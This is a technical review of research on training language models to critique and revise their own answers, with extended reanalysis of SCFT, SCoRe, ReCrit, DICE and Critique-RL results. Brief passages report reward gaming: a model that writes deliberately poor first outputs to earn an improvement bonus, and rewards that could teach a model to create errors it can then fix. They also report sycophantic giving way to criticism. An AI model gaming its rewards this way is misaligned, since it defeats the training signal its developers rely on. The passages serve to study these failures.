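Wang, Song and colleagues applied SCFT to three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is the smallest of the three with further reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on an equal number of its own correct solutions, a method they call self-distillation. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and GPQA.

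| Model | Before training | Self-distillation | SCFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

In these tests the models answer the questions without writing a separate critique. SCFT helped the two larger models but had almost no effect on the small ones, which may lack the capacity to learn from their own critiques. The style of the critiques also mattered. Training the 7B model on the short critiques from Critique Fine-Tuning's dataset lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.6% to 44.8%. Training it on its own long critiques instead raised its accuracy to 60.2%, as did training it on critiques by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

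### The Effective Reflection Ratio

To measure whether reflection had improved, Wang, Song and colleagues defined the Effective Reflection Ratio (ERR). It is the number of reflections in responses with a right final answer, divided by the number of reflections in all responses:

ERR = Σ Accuracy(yᵢ) · R(yᵢ) / Σ R(yᵢ)

Here Accuracy(yᵢ) is 1 if response yᵢ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R(yᵢ) is the number of reflections in it, which they count by looking for keywords. Take three invented responses:

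| Response | Final answer | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2 |
| B | Wrong | 5 |
| C | Wrong | 3 |

The ERR is 2/10, or 0.2. If the model makes a better start on C and gets it right, but still writes the same three reflections, the ERR rises to 5/10, or 0.5, even if those reflections had no effect. The ERR can also rise when no more answers are right. If B in the original set is still wrong but has one reflection instead of five, the ERR goes from 0.2 to 2/6, or 0.33.

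It's possible to separate these two effects. Let A be accuracy, and let k be the average number of reflections in a right response divided by the average number in a wrong one. Then

ERR = Ak / (Ak + 1 − A).

If right and wrong responses contain equally many reflections on average, k is 1 and the ERR equals the accuracy. On AIME 2024, the 7B model had an accuracy of 55.6% and an ERR of 0.26 before training, which gives a k of about 0.28. Its wrong responses therefore contained, on average, about 3.6 times as many reflections as its right ones. SCFT raised accuracy to 60.2% and the ERR to 0.38, which gives a k of about 0.41. If k had not changed, the higher accuracy would have raised the ERR only to 0.30. Most of the increase therefore came from reflections becoming less concentrated in wrong responses. Reflection may have become more useful, or the model may have done less fruitless reflection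 on problems it was going to get wrong anyway.

Keywords are also a poor guide to whether a model is checking anything. Liu and colleagues, who counted them in right and wrong responses, left "wait" off their list because it doesn't necessarily signal reflection. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked instead for changes of strategy in more than a million responses from small models during GRPO training. These changes appeared in only about 6.3% of responses and usually went with lower accuracy, but prompting a model to reconsider helped when it was especially uncertain.

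The ERR gives full credit for every reflection in a right response, including those that come after the model has already found the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure. A language model found every point in a response where a candidate answer appeared, and each candidate was then checked. Across eight reasoning models and five maths benchmarks, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. One of the eight models was the 7B model that Wang, Song and colleagues started from. Reflection after the first candidate slightly lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024, from 53.3% to 52.1%, but raised it by 2.9 points over all five benchmarks.

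### The mix experiment

To find the best mix, Wang, Song and colleagues trained the 7B model seven times, each time with 1,000 corrective critiques and between 0 and 3,000 confirming ones. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, estimated from 16 attempts per problem. Pass@16 is the share of problems the model gets right at least once in 16 attempts. All figures are averages over the same four benchmarks.

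| Corrective critiques | Confirming critiques | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 58.5% | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 60.8% | 84.9% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 61.7% | 86.4% | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60.7% | 85.0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 60.3% | 85.0% | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 60.8% | 86.3% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 60.2% | 84.7% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 60.2% | 85.8% | 0.39 |

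The mix with 500 confirming critiques did best on all three measures, which is the basis for the 2:1 ratio. But the six mixes with confirming critiques span only 1.5 points of Pass@1, and the results don't form a smooth curve. Accuracy falls after 500, recovers at 2,000 to the same level as with no confirming critiques, and falls again. If 2:1 were a real optimum, we would expect mixes close to it to do better than distant ones.

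Scores vary between tests because the models sample their answers at random. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), repeated tests of the same finished models on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem, gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. With 16 attempts, the noise should be about 1.4 times as large. If both AIME tests vary that much, the average over four benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.35 to 0.6 points, even if the other two benchmarks add no noise. The average scores of the seven SCFT mixes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. This comparison is rough because the noise figures come from other models, but it suggests that the results would look much the same if the mix made no difference. Training the same mix twice would add more variation.

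The total amount of data also grew, from 1,000 critiques to 4,000, as the share of confirming ones rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of having more data. Wang, Song and colleagues varied the total separately, from 1,000 to 6,000 critiques at the 2:1 ratio, and found that the gains levelled off. That makes it less likely that extra data hurt the larger mixes, but they used the 1.5B model, which SCFT barely helped. Every mix also included corrective critiques, so the experiment can't show whether they are needed.

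The experiment measured how well the models answer questions, not how well they critique answers. Researchers usually include confirming critiques to stop a critic from faulting right answers. Testing whether they do would require giving each of the seven models a set of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each it changed.

The general benefit of SCFT is better supported. Even the worst mix scored 60.2%, compared with 58.5% before training and 59.1% after self-distillation. The reported 61.7% is probably a little too high, since it is the best of seven results on the same benchmarks.

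Kang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the ratio, although they used reflections within a solution instead of separate critiques. They collected 6,000 maths problems for which Qwen3-8B had written two kinds of correct solution, one that corrected a wrong candidate answer and one in which every candidate was right from the start. They then trained two models on all 6,000 problems, varying only which kind of solution they used for each problem.

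| Share of solutions with a correction | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 44.8% |
| 0% | 26.9% | 44.1% |

Neither model shows a trend, and the mix that was best for Llama was worst for Qwen. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one also stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no sign that training on more corrections raised it. Separately, Kang and colleagues trained models on solutions with one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest solutions gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first candidates and only 0.3 from later reflection. SCFT may work similarly. A long critique shows the model a second way to solve a problem, which could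 improve its first answers whether the critique corrects or confirms.

### Does the trained model critique better?

Wang, Song and colleagues tested critiquing directly, but only for the finished models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct got 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right. Each critic then read its answers and gave final answers of its own. This isn't quite self-critique, since the critics read another model's answers. The shares below are of all 30 problems.

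| Critic | Accuracy after critique | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20.0% | 3.3% (1 problem) | 6.7% (2 problems) |
| After SCFT | 33.3% | 13.3% (4) | 3.3% (1) |
| After SCFT on R1's critiques | 40.0% | 20.0% (6) | 3.3% (1) |
| After SCFT and reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 30.0% (9) | 3.3% (1) |

Wang, Song and colleagues conclude that training made the critic better at telling right answers from wrong ones and stopped it from turning right answers into wrong ones. But the fall in the right-to-wrong rate from 6.7% to 3.3% is a change from two problems to one. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores from single runs had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds, with AIME 2024 among the worst cases, and they recommend averaging at least ten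 runs. The rise from one corrected answer to nine is too large to dismiss as noise, but a rise from one to four could easily be chance.

The 7B model does better on AIME 2024 when it solves the problems from scratch than when it critiques another model's answers. The original model scores 55.6% on its own and 20.0% as a critic, and after SCFT those scores rise to 60.2% and 33.3%. Much of the critic's improvement could therefore come from discarding bad solutions and starting again more often. That is useful, but it doesn't require the critic to find the error. The test also has only seven right answers, too few to show whether the critic would leave good solutions alone.

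### Rewarding good reflection

The reinforcement stage, Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards (RLERR), starts from the SCFT model. It uses GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems, with eight attempts at each. A strong language model such as GPT-4o acts as the judge. It reads the whole attempt, finds the points where the model stopped to check itself, and gives a score from 0 to 10 based on five principles:

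- **Truthfulness:** the reflection correctly judges whether the previous step was right.
- **Constructiveness:** it offers a valid correction or a specific next step.
- **Specificity:** it says exactly where the error is.
- **Substantiveness:** it involves real checking, such as deriving a formula again.
- **Information gain:** it breaks out of a loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

Truthfulness takes priority, so the judge can give at most 2 points to a reflection that misjudges whether a step is correct, however detailed it is. This cap penalises over-critiquing and under-critiquing equally, but the rest of the scale favours correction. Reflections that add nothing get 3 to 5 points, those that find and fix an error get 6 to 8, and those that show insight, for example by verifying the answer with a different method, get 9 or 10. A quick, correct check that finds nothing wrong has no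 obvious place on this scale, so the scoring could teach a model to check more than necessary, or even to make mistakes that it can then fix.

The judge is also given only the problem and the attempt, not the known answer, so the cap is only as reliable as the judge's maths. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering, and it was probably worse at these problems than the 7B model. A reward for the right final answer would partly protect against the judge's mistakes. The formula for RLERR includes only the judge's score, but in the experiments the method is described as combining both rewards.

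RLERR raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 61.7% to 65.1% and its ERR from 0.43 to 0.54. DeepScaleR's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 50.7%. More than half of the 7B model's gain came from GPQA, where its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 57.0% even though the training problems were all maths. Its accuracy on MATH fell slightly, from 92.4% to 92.2%.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to rewarding reflection. Wang, Song and colleagues compared the rewards only for DeepScaleR on AIME 2024. Accuracy levelled off at around 42–44% when they rewarded only the final answer or only the reflections, and peaked near 49% when they rewarded both. But the RLERR model in their main results scored 44.2% on the same test, so the advantage seems to depend heavily on when in training one measures it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce large gains without improving reflection. Kang and colleagues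 compared a different 7B model before and after such training and found that better first answers had added 7.7 points and reflection only 0.1.

Wang, Song and colleagues warn that their training could make a model overly cautious, so that it sometimes tries to correct valid reasoning. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, calls the result an "Oops Moment". While training a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct final answers, the group saw it reach the correct answer, 11, then re-examine the problem and finish with 17.

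A case that Wang, Song and colleagues present as a success comes close to this. The problem asks for the smallest number base in which more than ten two-digit numbers have digits that add up to the number's square root. The original 7B model found the right answer, 211, but then questioned it and ended up with 5 after 32,225 tokens. The trained model also found 211 and questioned it because the number seemed too large, but it kept the answer after rechecking a smaller case, using 14,556 tokens. Its reason for questioning the answer was poor, and the recheck didn't really prove that 211 was right.

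### DICE: a small model correcting a large one

In *DICE*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the mix of correcting and confirming critiques in a setting where the trained model always starts with an existing answer, which it could make worse. Large models often solve a problem but fail to present the answer in a required format, such as XML. In DICE, the large model answers in ordinary language, and a small model analyses that answer and writes the final version. To make the training data, the small model writes an analysis and an answer, and the developers keep both if the answer is right. If it is wrong, the small model tries again after being shown the known answer. Supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO train the small model to give the right answer in the right format.

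On each of five benchmarks, the small model changed fewer than 2% of all answers from right to wrong. Two earlier methods, Aligner and CoBB, corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to having the small model analyse an answer before changing it.

For the ratio test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples from MATH and varied how many of the large model's answers were right. Unlike in the SCFT experiment, the total number of examples stayed the same. They then paired each version of the small model with four larger models.

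| Larger model | 25% right | 50% right | 75% right | 100% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.6% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 34.0% | 34.4% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.4% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| Average | 60.5% | 63.8% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

An even split of right and wrong answers had the best average score, and Li and colleagues recommend it as the most robust choice. Generation and Critique RL, a reinforcement-learning method, also uses an even split. But the versions trained on 50%, 75% and 100% right answers had average scores within a point of each other, and each test had only 500 questions. The version trained only on right answers had the second-best average, probably because its task was mostly to keep the answer and fix the format.

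Li and colleagues also suggest that the best share depends on the larger model. Training on mostly right answers teaches the small model to accept the answers it is given, which suits a strong larger model, while training on more wrong answers teaches it to correct them, which suits a weak one. The break-even formula would predict this, since the small model can turn more right answers into wrong ones when the larger model is strong. The table offers some support, as Qwen2.5-72B did best with 75% right answers and the other three with 50%, although the gaps are mostly small.

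The drop at 25% is clearer, averaging about 3 points and appearing with every partner except Llama. Li and colleagues think that a model this small can't learn to correct reliably from mostly wrong answers. SCRIT's much larger critic did slightly better with 25% correct solutions than with 75%, which fits that explanation. SCFT showed no such drop even without any confirming critiques, but its mix experiment never gave the model a finished answer that it could make worse.

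## SCoRe and ReCrit: rewarding the change from first to second answer

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can penalise a model for its own bad revisions. A reward based only on whether the final answer is right gives a model that corrected an error the same credit as one that was right both times. SCoRe and ReCrit instead use rewards that depend on both the first and second answers.

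### Why fine-tuning on corrections failed

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) introduces SCoRe, which trains a model to answer a question, reread its answer and answer again. The model writes no separate critique. Before the second attempt, it is told that there might be an error in the solution and asked to correct the error, if any.

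They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH in two ways. STaR keeps the model's own pairs of attempts in which a wrong answer became right. Pair-SFT builds artificial pairs from a wrong solution and a right one. For each method, they also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The last two columns are shares of all 500 test problems.

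| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR, corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT, corrections only | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The original model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, probably in part because the instruction hints at an error. Training on STaR's corrections made this worse. Adding right-to-right pairs, in which both answers are correct, nearly eliminated these losses but also halved the corrections. With the same addition to Pair-SFT, revision no longer fixed or spoiled any answers. Unlike the SCFT mix experiment, this one tested revision, and the confirming examples clearly affected the results.

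Another problem with fine-tuning was that, as training went on, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in programming, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. SCRIT's small gain in self-critique is consistent with this pattern.

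### The drift towards unchanged answers

In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its current mistakes, which should solve the second problem. Kumar and colleagues tried rewarding the model only for a correct second answer. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model was soon repeating its first answer on most second attempts.

They attribute this to a model having two ways to earn full reward on the training problems. It can learn to correct its errors, or to get the problems right the first time and repeat its answer. Both work equally well during training, but only correction helps when the model gets a new problem wrong. The drift toward repeating answers also reinforces itself, because a model that rarely changes its answer produces few successful changes to reward.

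Other teams have seen the same collapse. *PAG* (2025) tracked how often the second answer differed from the first while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. The share of changed answers fell rapidly under plain two-attempt training, and a re-implementation of SCoRe only partly prevented this. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart. When each attempt was trained separately, the model repeated its first output in 63% of samples, and second attempts improved the score by an average of only 0.05%.

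### SCoRe's two stages and progress bonus

SCoRe's first stage rewards a right second answer while holding the first answers close to those of the original model. It maximises the average of

r₂ − β · KL(first answers now ‖ original first answers),

where r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. Because the first answers can't improve much, the model has to earn its reward by revising them.

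The second stage trains both answers. The first earns r₁, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The second earns r₂ plus a progress bonus:

second-answer reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10.

A smaller KL penalty applies to both answers. Leaving that aside, the rewards are:

| Change | First answer earns | Second answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 0 | 11 |
| Right to right | 1 | 1 |
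| Right to wrong | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, for a given first answer, a right second answer always earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether it corrects an error or keeps a right answer, so the bonus doesn't favour correcting over confirming. It mainly gives the second answer much more weight than the first. It also distinguishes a successful correction from a right answer that the model merely repeated.

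SCoRe gives the first answer no credit for what happens later. If the first answer shared the improvement bonus, the model could increase its reward by starting badly, as *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) points out. This happened in *MM-ReCoder*, which trained both attempts on a shared reward. Even a small improvement bonus led the model to write extremely poor first outputs, and counting the first output's score towards the reward only partly fixed this.

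Kumar and colleagues tried passing 80% of the second answer's reward back to the first answer, with α = 1, and the model again collapsed to unchanged answers. This fits the arithmetic, since the first attempt gets 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 if a right answer stays right and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if a wrong answer is corrected, so the reward is still slightly higher for being right at first. With α = 10, a correction would get 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, and the reward would be far higher for starting wrong.

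After training with the full method, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% on its first answers to the MATH problems and 64.4% on its second. In revising its 500 answers, it corrected 29 wrong ones and spoiled 7 right ones, compared with 23 and 79 before training. The net effect of revision therefore improved by 15.6 points, the paper's headline result, but 14.4 of those points came from spoiling fewer right answers. The starting point was also unusually bad. The programming results are better evidence that SCoRe teaches correction. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected 25 answers and spoiled 5 after training, compared with 13 and 8 before.

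Each part of SCoRe seems to help, though the differences are small. Second-answer accuracy on MATH was 64.4% with the full method, 61.4% without the first stage (15 fewer problems correct), and 62.6% without the bonus (9 fewer). A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to answer once reached 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answers.

A fairer test gives both approaches the same number of attempts. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 solutions with one revision each raised it by 10.5. At least for this model and these problems, this answers the objection by Huang and colleagues that voting might be a better use of extra attempts. More rounds of revision added little.

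### ReCrit's four outcomes

In *ReCrit* (May 2026), Xu, Zhou and colleagues, a different team from Double-Checker's, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on science questions. The model answers, receives a message about its answer, and answers again. The message may oppose the answer, support it or neutrally ask for verification.

These messages come from templates, not from the model's own critique, and they give no information about the right answer. ReCrit therefore trains a model to respond to outside feedback. Any self-critique happens in the reasoning that precedes the second answer. Mixing the three attitudes is meant to stop the model from learning to change its answer whenever it is criticized.

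An automatic judge marks both answers, and the pair determines the reward:

| Change | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +1.0 |
| Right to right | +0.6 |
| Right to wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong to wrong | −0.1 |

Suppose a model starts with four right answers and four wrong ones. It could leave them all alone, or it could correct the four wrong ones and spoil the four right ones. Accuracy is the same either way. The total rewards for the second answers would be:

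| Reward | Leaves all eight alone | Corrects four, spoils four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right final answer | 4 | 4 |
| SCoRe, with α = 10 | 4 | 4 |
| ReCrit | 2 | 0 |

A reward on the final answer can't distinguish a model that never revises from one that revises often and badly. Neither can SCoRe's total reward, although its individual rewards can. ReCrit's weights favour leaving answers unchanged, because correcting a wrong answer raises the reward by 1.1 compared with leaving it, while spoiling a right answer lowers it by 1.6 compared with keeping it. Revision therefore increases the total reward only if the model corrects more than about 1.45 wrong answers for each right one it spoils, whereas accuracy improves if it corrects more than one.

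The way ReCrit compares attempts can discourage correct confirmations. Like GRPO, it scores each attempt against others at the same question, but those attempts may have started from different first answers. If three of four attempts correct an error and the fourth keeps a right answer, their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.6. The average is 0.9, so the fourth attempt gets a negative score, and training makes that confirmation less likely. *MM-ReCoder* avoids this by comparing second attempts that share the same first output. This produced strong self-correction, but slightly lower overall scores than training each attempt separately.

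*Know When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single response. It splits the response at each candidate answer, then rewards the text leading to a correct candidate and penalises the text leading to a wrong one. The reward shrinks with each repeated confirmation, which should discourage needless checking.

### More corrections and more losses

Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested ReCrit on ChemBench (chemistry), TRQA (biomedicine) and EarthSE (earth science). Average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for the 9-billion-parameter one, while first answers changed little. The table compares each original model with the full ReCrit system. Its last two columns are shares of all questions.

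| Model and test | Accuracy after feedback | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ChemBench | 53.0% → 61.0% | 1.0% → 16.5% | 1.5% → 6.0% |
| 4B, TRQA | 23.8% → 35.5% | 0% → 18.0% | 1.2% → 7.0% |
| 4B, EarthSE | 37.6% → 58.0% | 0% → 22.8% | 1.6% → 3.6% |
| 9B, ChemBench | 60.0% → 69.5% | 3.0% → 12.5% | 2.5% → 4.5% |
| 9B, TRQA | 31.4% → 41.3% | 1.7% → 14.5% | 2.3% → 5.2% |
| 9B, EarthSE | 44.8% → 56.0% | 3.6% → 13.6% | 3.2% → 4.0% |

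Losses of right answers rose in all six cases. On the 200 ChemBench questions, the number of right answers the 4B model spoiled rose from 3 to 12, or from 2.8% to 11.9% of the right ones. Its corrections rose from 2 to 33, a third of the wrong answers, so the result was a net gain in accuracy. The increase in spoiled answers is still unexpected for a method presented as a cure for giving way to criticism. The original models rarely gave way, and they rarely corrected a wrong answer. The full system mostly made them revise more often, and the revisions helped much more often than they hurt.

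The paper calls every change from a right answer to a wrong one "sycophancy", meaning undue deference to the user. That label is too broad, since a model can also make this change after a neutral or supportive message.

A breakdown for the 9B model, averaged over the three tests, shows where the extra losses came from. Each row adds something to the one before, except that the third row's reward replaces the second's.

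| Version | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward for the change between answers | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| Separate weights for the four outcomes | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| Finalization step | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

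Rewarding only the final answer increased corrections and losses by about the same amount, so accuracy barely changed. Rewarding the change between answers produced a model that, before the finalization step, made almost three times as many corrections as the original and had fewer losses. This comparison is the best evidence for ReCrit's central idea.

The finalization step then raised both rates sharply, adding 5.4 points of corrections and 2.9 points of losses. It uses another language model of the same size, trained separately by supervised fine-tuning, which reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses a final option. Xu, Zhou and colleagues say the step is meant to put answers into a consistent form. Some of the new "corrections" may be answers that the judge could not read before, but the added model also makes another attempt at the question when it reasons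 about it. Without this step, ReCrit's 53.00% was still well above the 48.9% of Critique-GRPO, the strongest alternative they tested. They give no similar breakdown for the 4B model.

The small penalty for staying wrong is also a compromise. In a separate experiment, raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the wrong-to-right rate from 3.48% to 5.09% of all questions, but raising it to 0.4 made corrections fall sharply and losses rise. A larger penalty encourages speculative changes. At 0.4, revising increases the total reward if the model corrects more than about 1.14 wrong answers for each right one it spoils, instead of 1.45. That could explain the extra losses, but not why corrections fell.

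Xu, Zhou and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning can't separate useful changes from harmful ones. In their tests, stronger fine-tuning increased both, and with the strongest fine-tuning, harmful changes outnumbered useful ones. But their main fine-tuning baseline was trained on single question-and-answer pairs, without revisions, so we can't conclude much from these tests about fine-tuning on a good mix of critiques.

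ReCrit saves training time by ending each round once 75% of the attempts have a second answer. It treats the rest as if the model had repeated its first answer, so some rewards for keeping an answer go to attempts that never produced a second one. Accuracy with the 75% cutoff was 55.59%, slightly below the 56.42% reached when every attempt finished. With a 60% cutoff, it fell to 53.59%.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reason for a change is sound. In one published example, the question is about the main advantage of a method for calculating how water vapour absorbs sunlight. The model first rejected an option about precomputed tables on the grounds that the method didn't need them. When asked to verify its reasoning, it switched to that option because tables generally make climate calculations efficient, without settling whether this method uses them.

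### Giving way to unfounded criticism

ReCrit's templates give the model no argument to assess. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) uses challenges that argue against the model's answer. This is closer to a model reading a detailed but mistaken critique that it wrote itself. The test has 327 questions and 17 challengers, including frontier models and the tested model itself.

| Model | Ends right when it was right and the challenger wrong | Ends right when it was wrong and the challenger right |
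|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1% | 93.2% |

The models were good at accepting valid criticism mainly because they accepted most criticism.

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained Qwen3-8B with SCoRe. Its average accuracy after a challenge rose from 50.0% to 53.2% over nine benchmarks, but it was no better at defending right answers. In a separate comparison on their own test, the SCoRe-trained model gave up a right answer in 12.2% of all cases, compared with 10.3% for the original model, a difference within the noise. Its defense may not have improved because SCoRe's training asks the model to review its work without presenting a case against it.

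Their own method, Self-Disagreement, has the model argue against itself:

1. The model answers the question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if the answer seems right. It doesn't see the reference answer.
3. The model reads the argument, decides whether the opposing answer is right, and then gives a final answer.

The model gets a reward of 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right verdict on the opposing answer, and 1 for a right final answer. The reward for the final answer doubles if the first answer and the opposing answer were both wrong. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer, or if its first answer was wrong and it rejects a correct challenge and stays wrong. It gets no reward for the opposing argument, so it has no incentive to make its objections weak.

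In the comparison with SCoRe, Qwen3-8B gave up a right answer in only 1.0% of cases after this training. Across all 17 challengers, it kept its right answer 88.9% of the time when the challenger was wrong. But when the challenger was right and the model was wrong, it switched to the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Gemma's figures moved the same way, to 89.5% and 55.4%. Equal penalties didn't prevent a large shift towards holding firm. Abbasloo and Cheng note that earlier work on persuasion found that training a model only to resist, or only to accept, overcorrects.

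Training made the models more discerning as well as firmer. Before training, Qwen3-8B's odds of holding its position were 6.0 times as high when it was right as when the challenger was right. Training raised this ratio to 9.1, and raised Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6. Abbasloo and Cheng also biased the original Gemma towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. Given the same first answers and challenges, the biased model still scored 7.5 points lower than the trained one against one outside challenger and 4.4 points lower against another.

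The content of the criticism mattered too. When a fixed passage of vague objections replaced the model's arguments, Qwen3-8B's average gain across the nine benchmarks fell from 5.9 points to 2.7. Part of that drop may come from the verdict reward, because the passage proposes no answer and the right verdict is always to reject it. Still, ReCrit might work better if it replaced its templates with specific arguments, some right and some wrong.

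## Critique-RL: rewards that make a critic too cautious or too eager

SCoRe and ReCrit train the model that answers the questions, so it can raise its reward by getting more of them right the first time. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by splitting the work between two models. An actor answers the question, a critic judges the answer and suggests improvements, and the actor revises. Reinforcement learning trains only the critic, so the critic can raise its reward only by writing better critiques.

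The actor and the critic start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, without a stronger teacher model, then teaches the actor to solve problems and respond to critiques, and the critic to write critiques. This is self-critique in the sense that the critic assesses answers from a differently trained copy of itself. The two probably share many gaps in knowledge, but they become less alike as the critic learns.

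### Scoring a critique by the revision

The obvious way to score a critique is to measure how well the actor does after reading it. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke et al., 2023) does this for agents. After a failed attempt, a small model reads the record, explains what went wrong and adds its explanation to the agent's prompt. Its reward is the score of the next attempt minus the score of the failed one. This critic doesn't have to judge whether the attempt succeeded, because it is given the score.

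*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL, a method for training a critic to assess computer programs without seeing test results. The critic and the fixed actor both start from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The critic first learns from critiques that the model wrote when it could see the test results. It is then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

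| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The fine-tuned critic led the actor to break 38% of its correct programs. Reinforcement learning cut this to 11% and produced more corrections, but it barely improved the critic's verdicts. Xie and colleagues measured the verdicts with separate F1 scores for passing and failing programs. Each score combines the share of those programs the critic identifies with how often it is right when it applies that label. Fine-tuning raised the average of the two scores from 61.2% to 68.6%. Reinforcement learning raised it only to 69.1%, because one score rose by 3.8 points while the other fell by 2.4.

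### Three rewards, two kinds of failure

Xi and colleagues tried three rewards of this kind with the 3B models on GSM8K. CTRL uses the first, the revision reward, and Retroformer uses the second, the improvement reward. The third, the correction reward, gives extra weight to fixing errors.

| Change | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
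| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revision and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it hardly got better at fixing wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too eager, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones. Each reward also made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. The shifts were small, with the right-to-wrong rate moving by less than about a percentage point.

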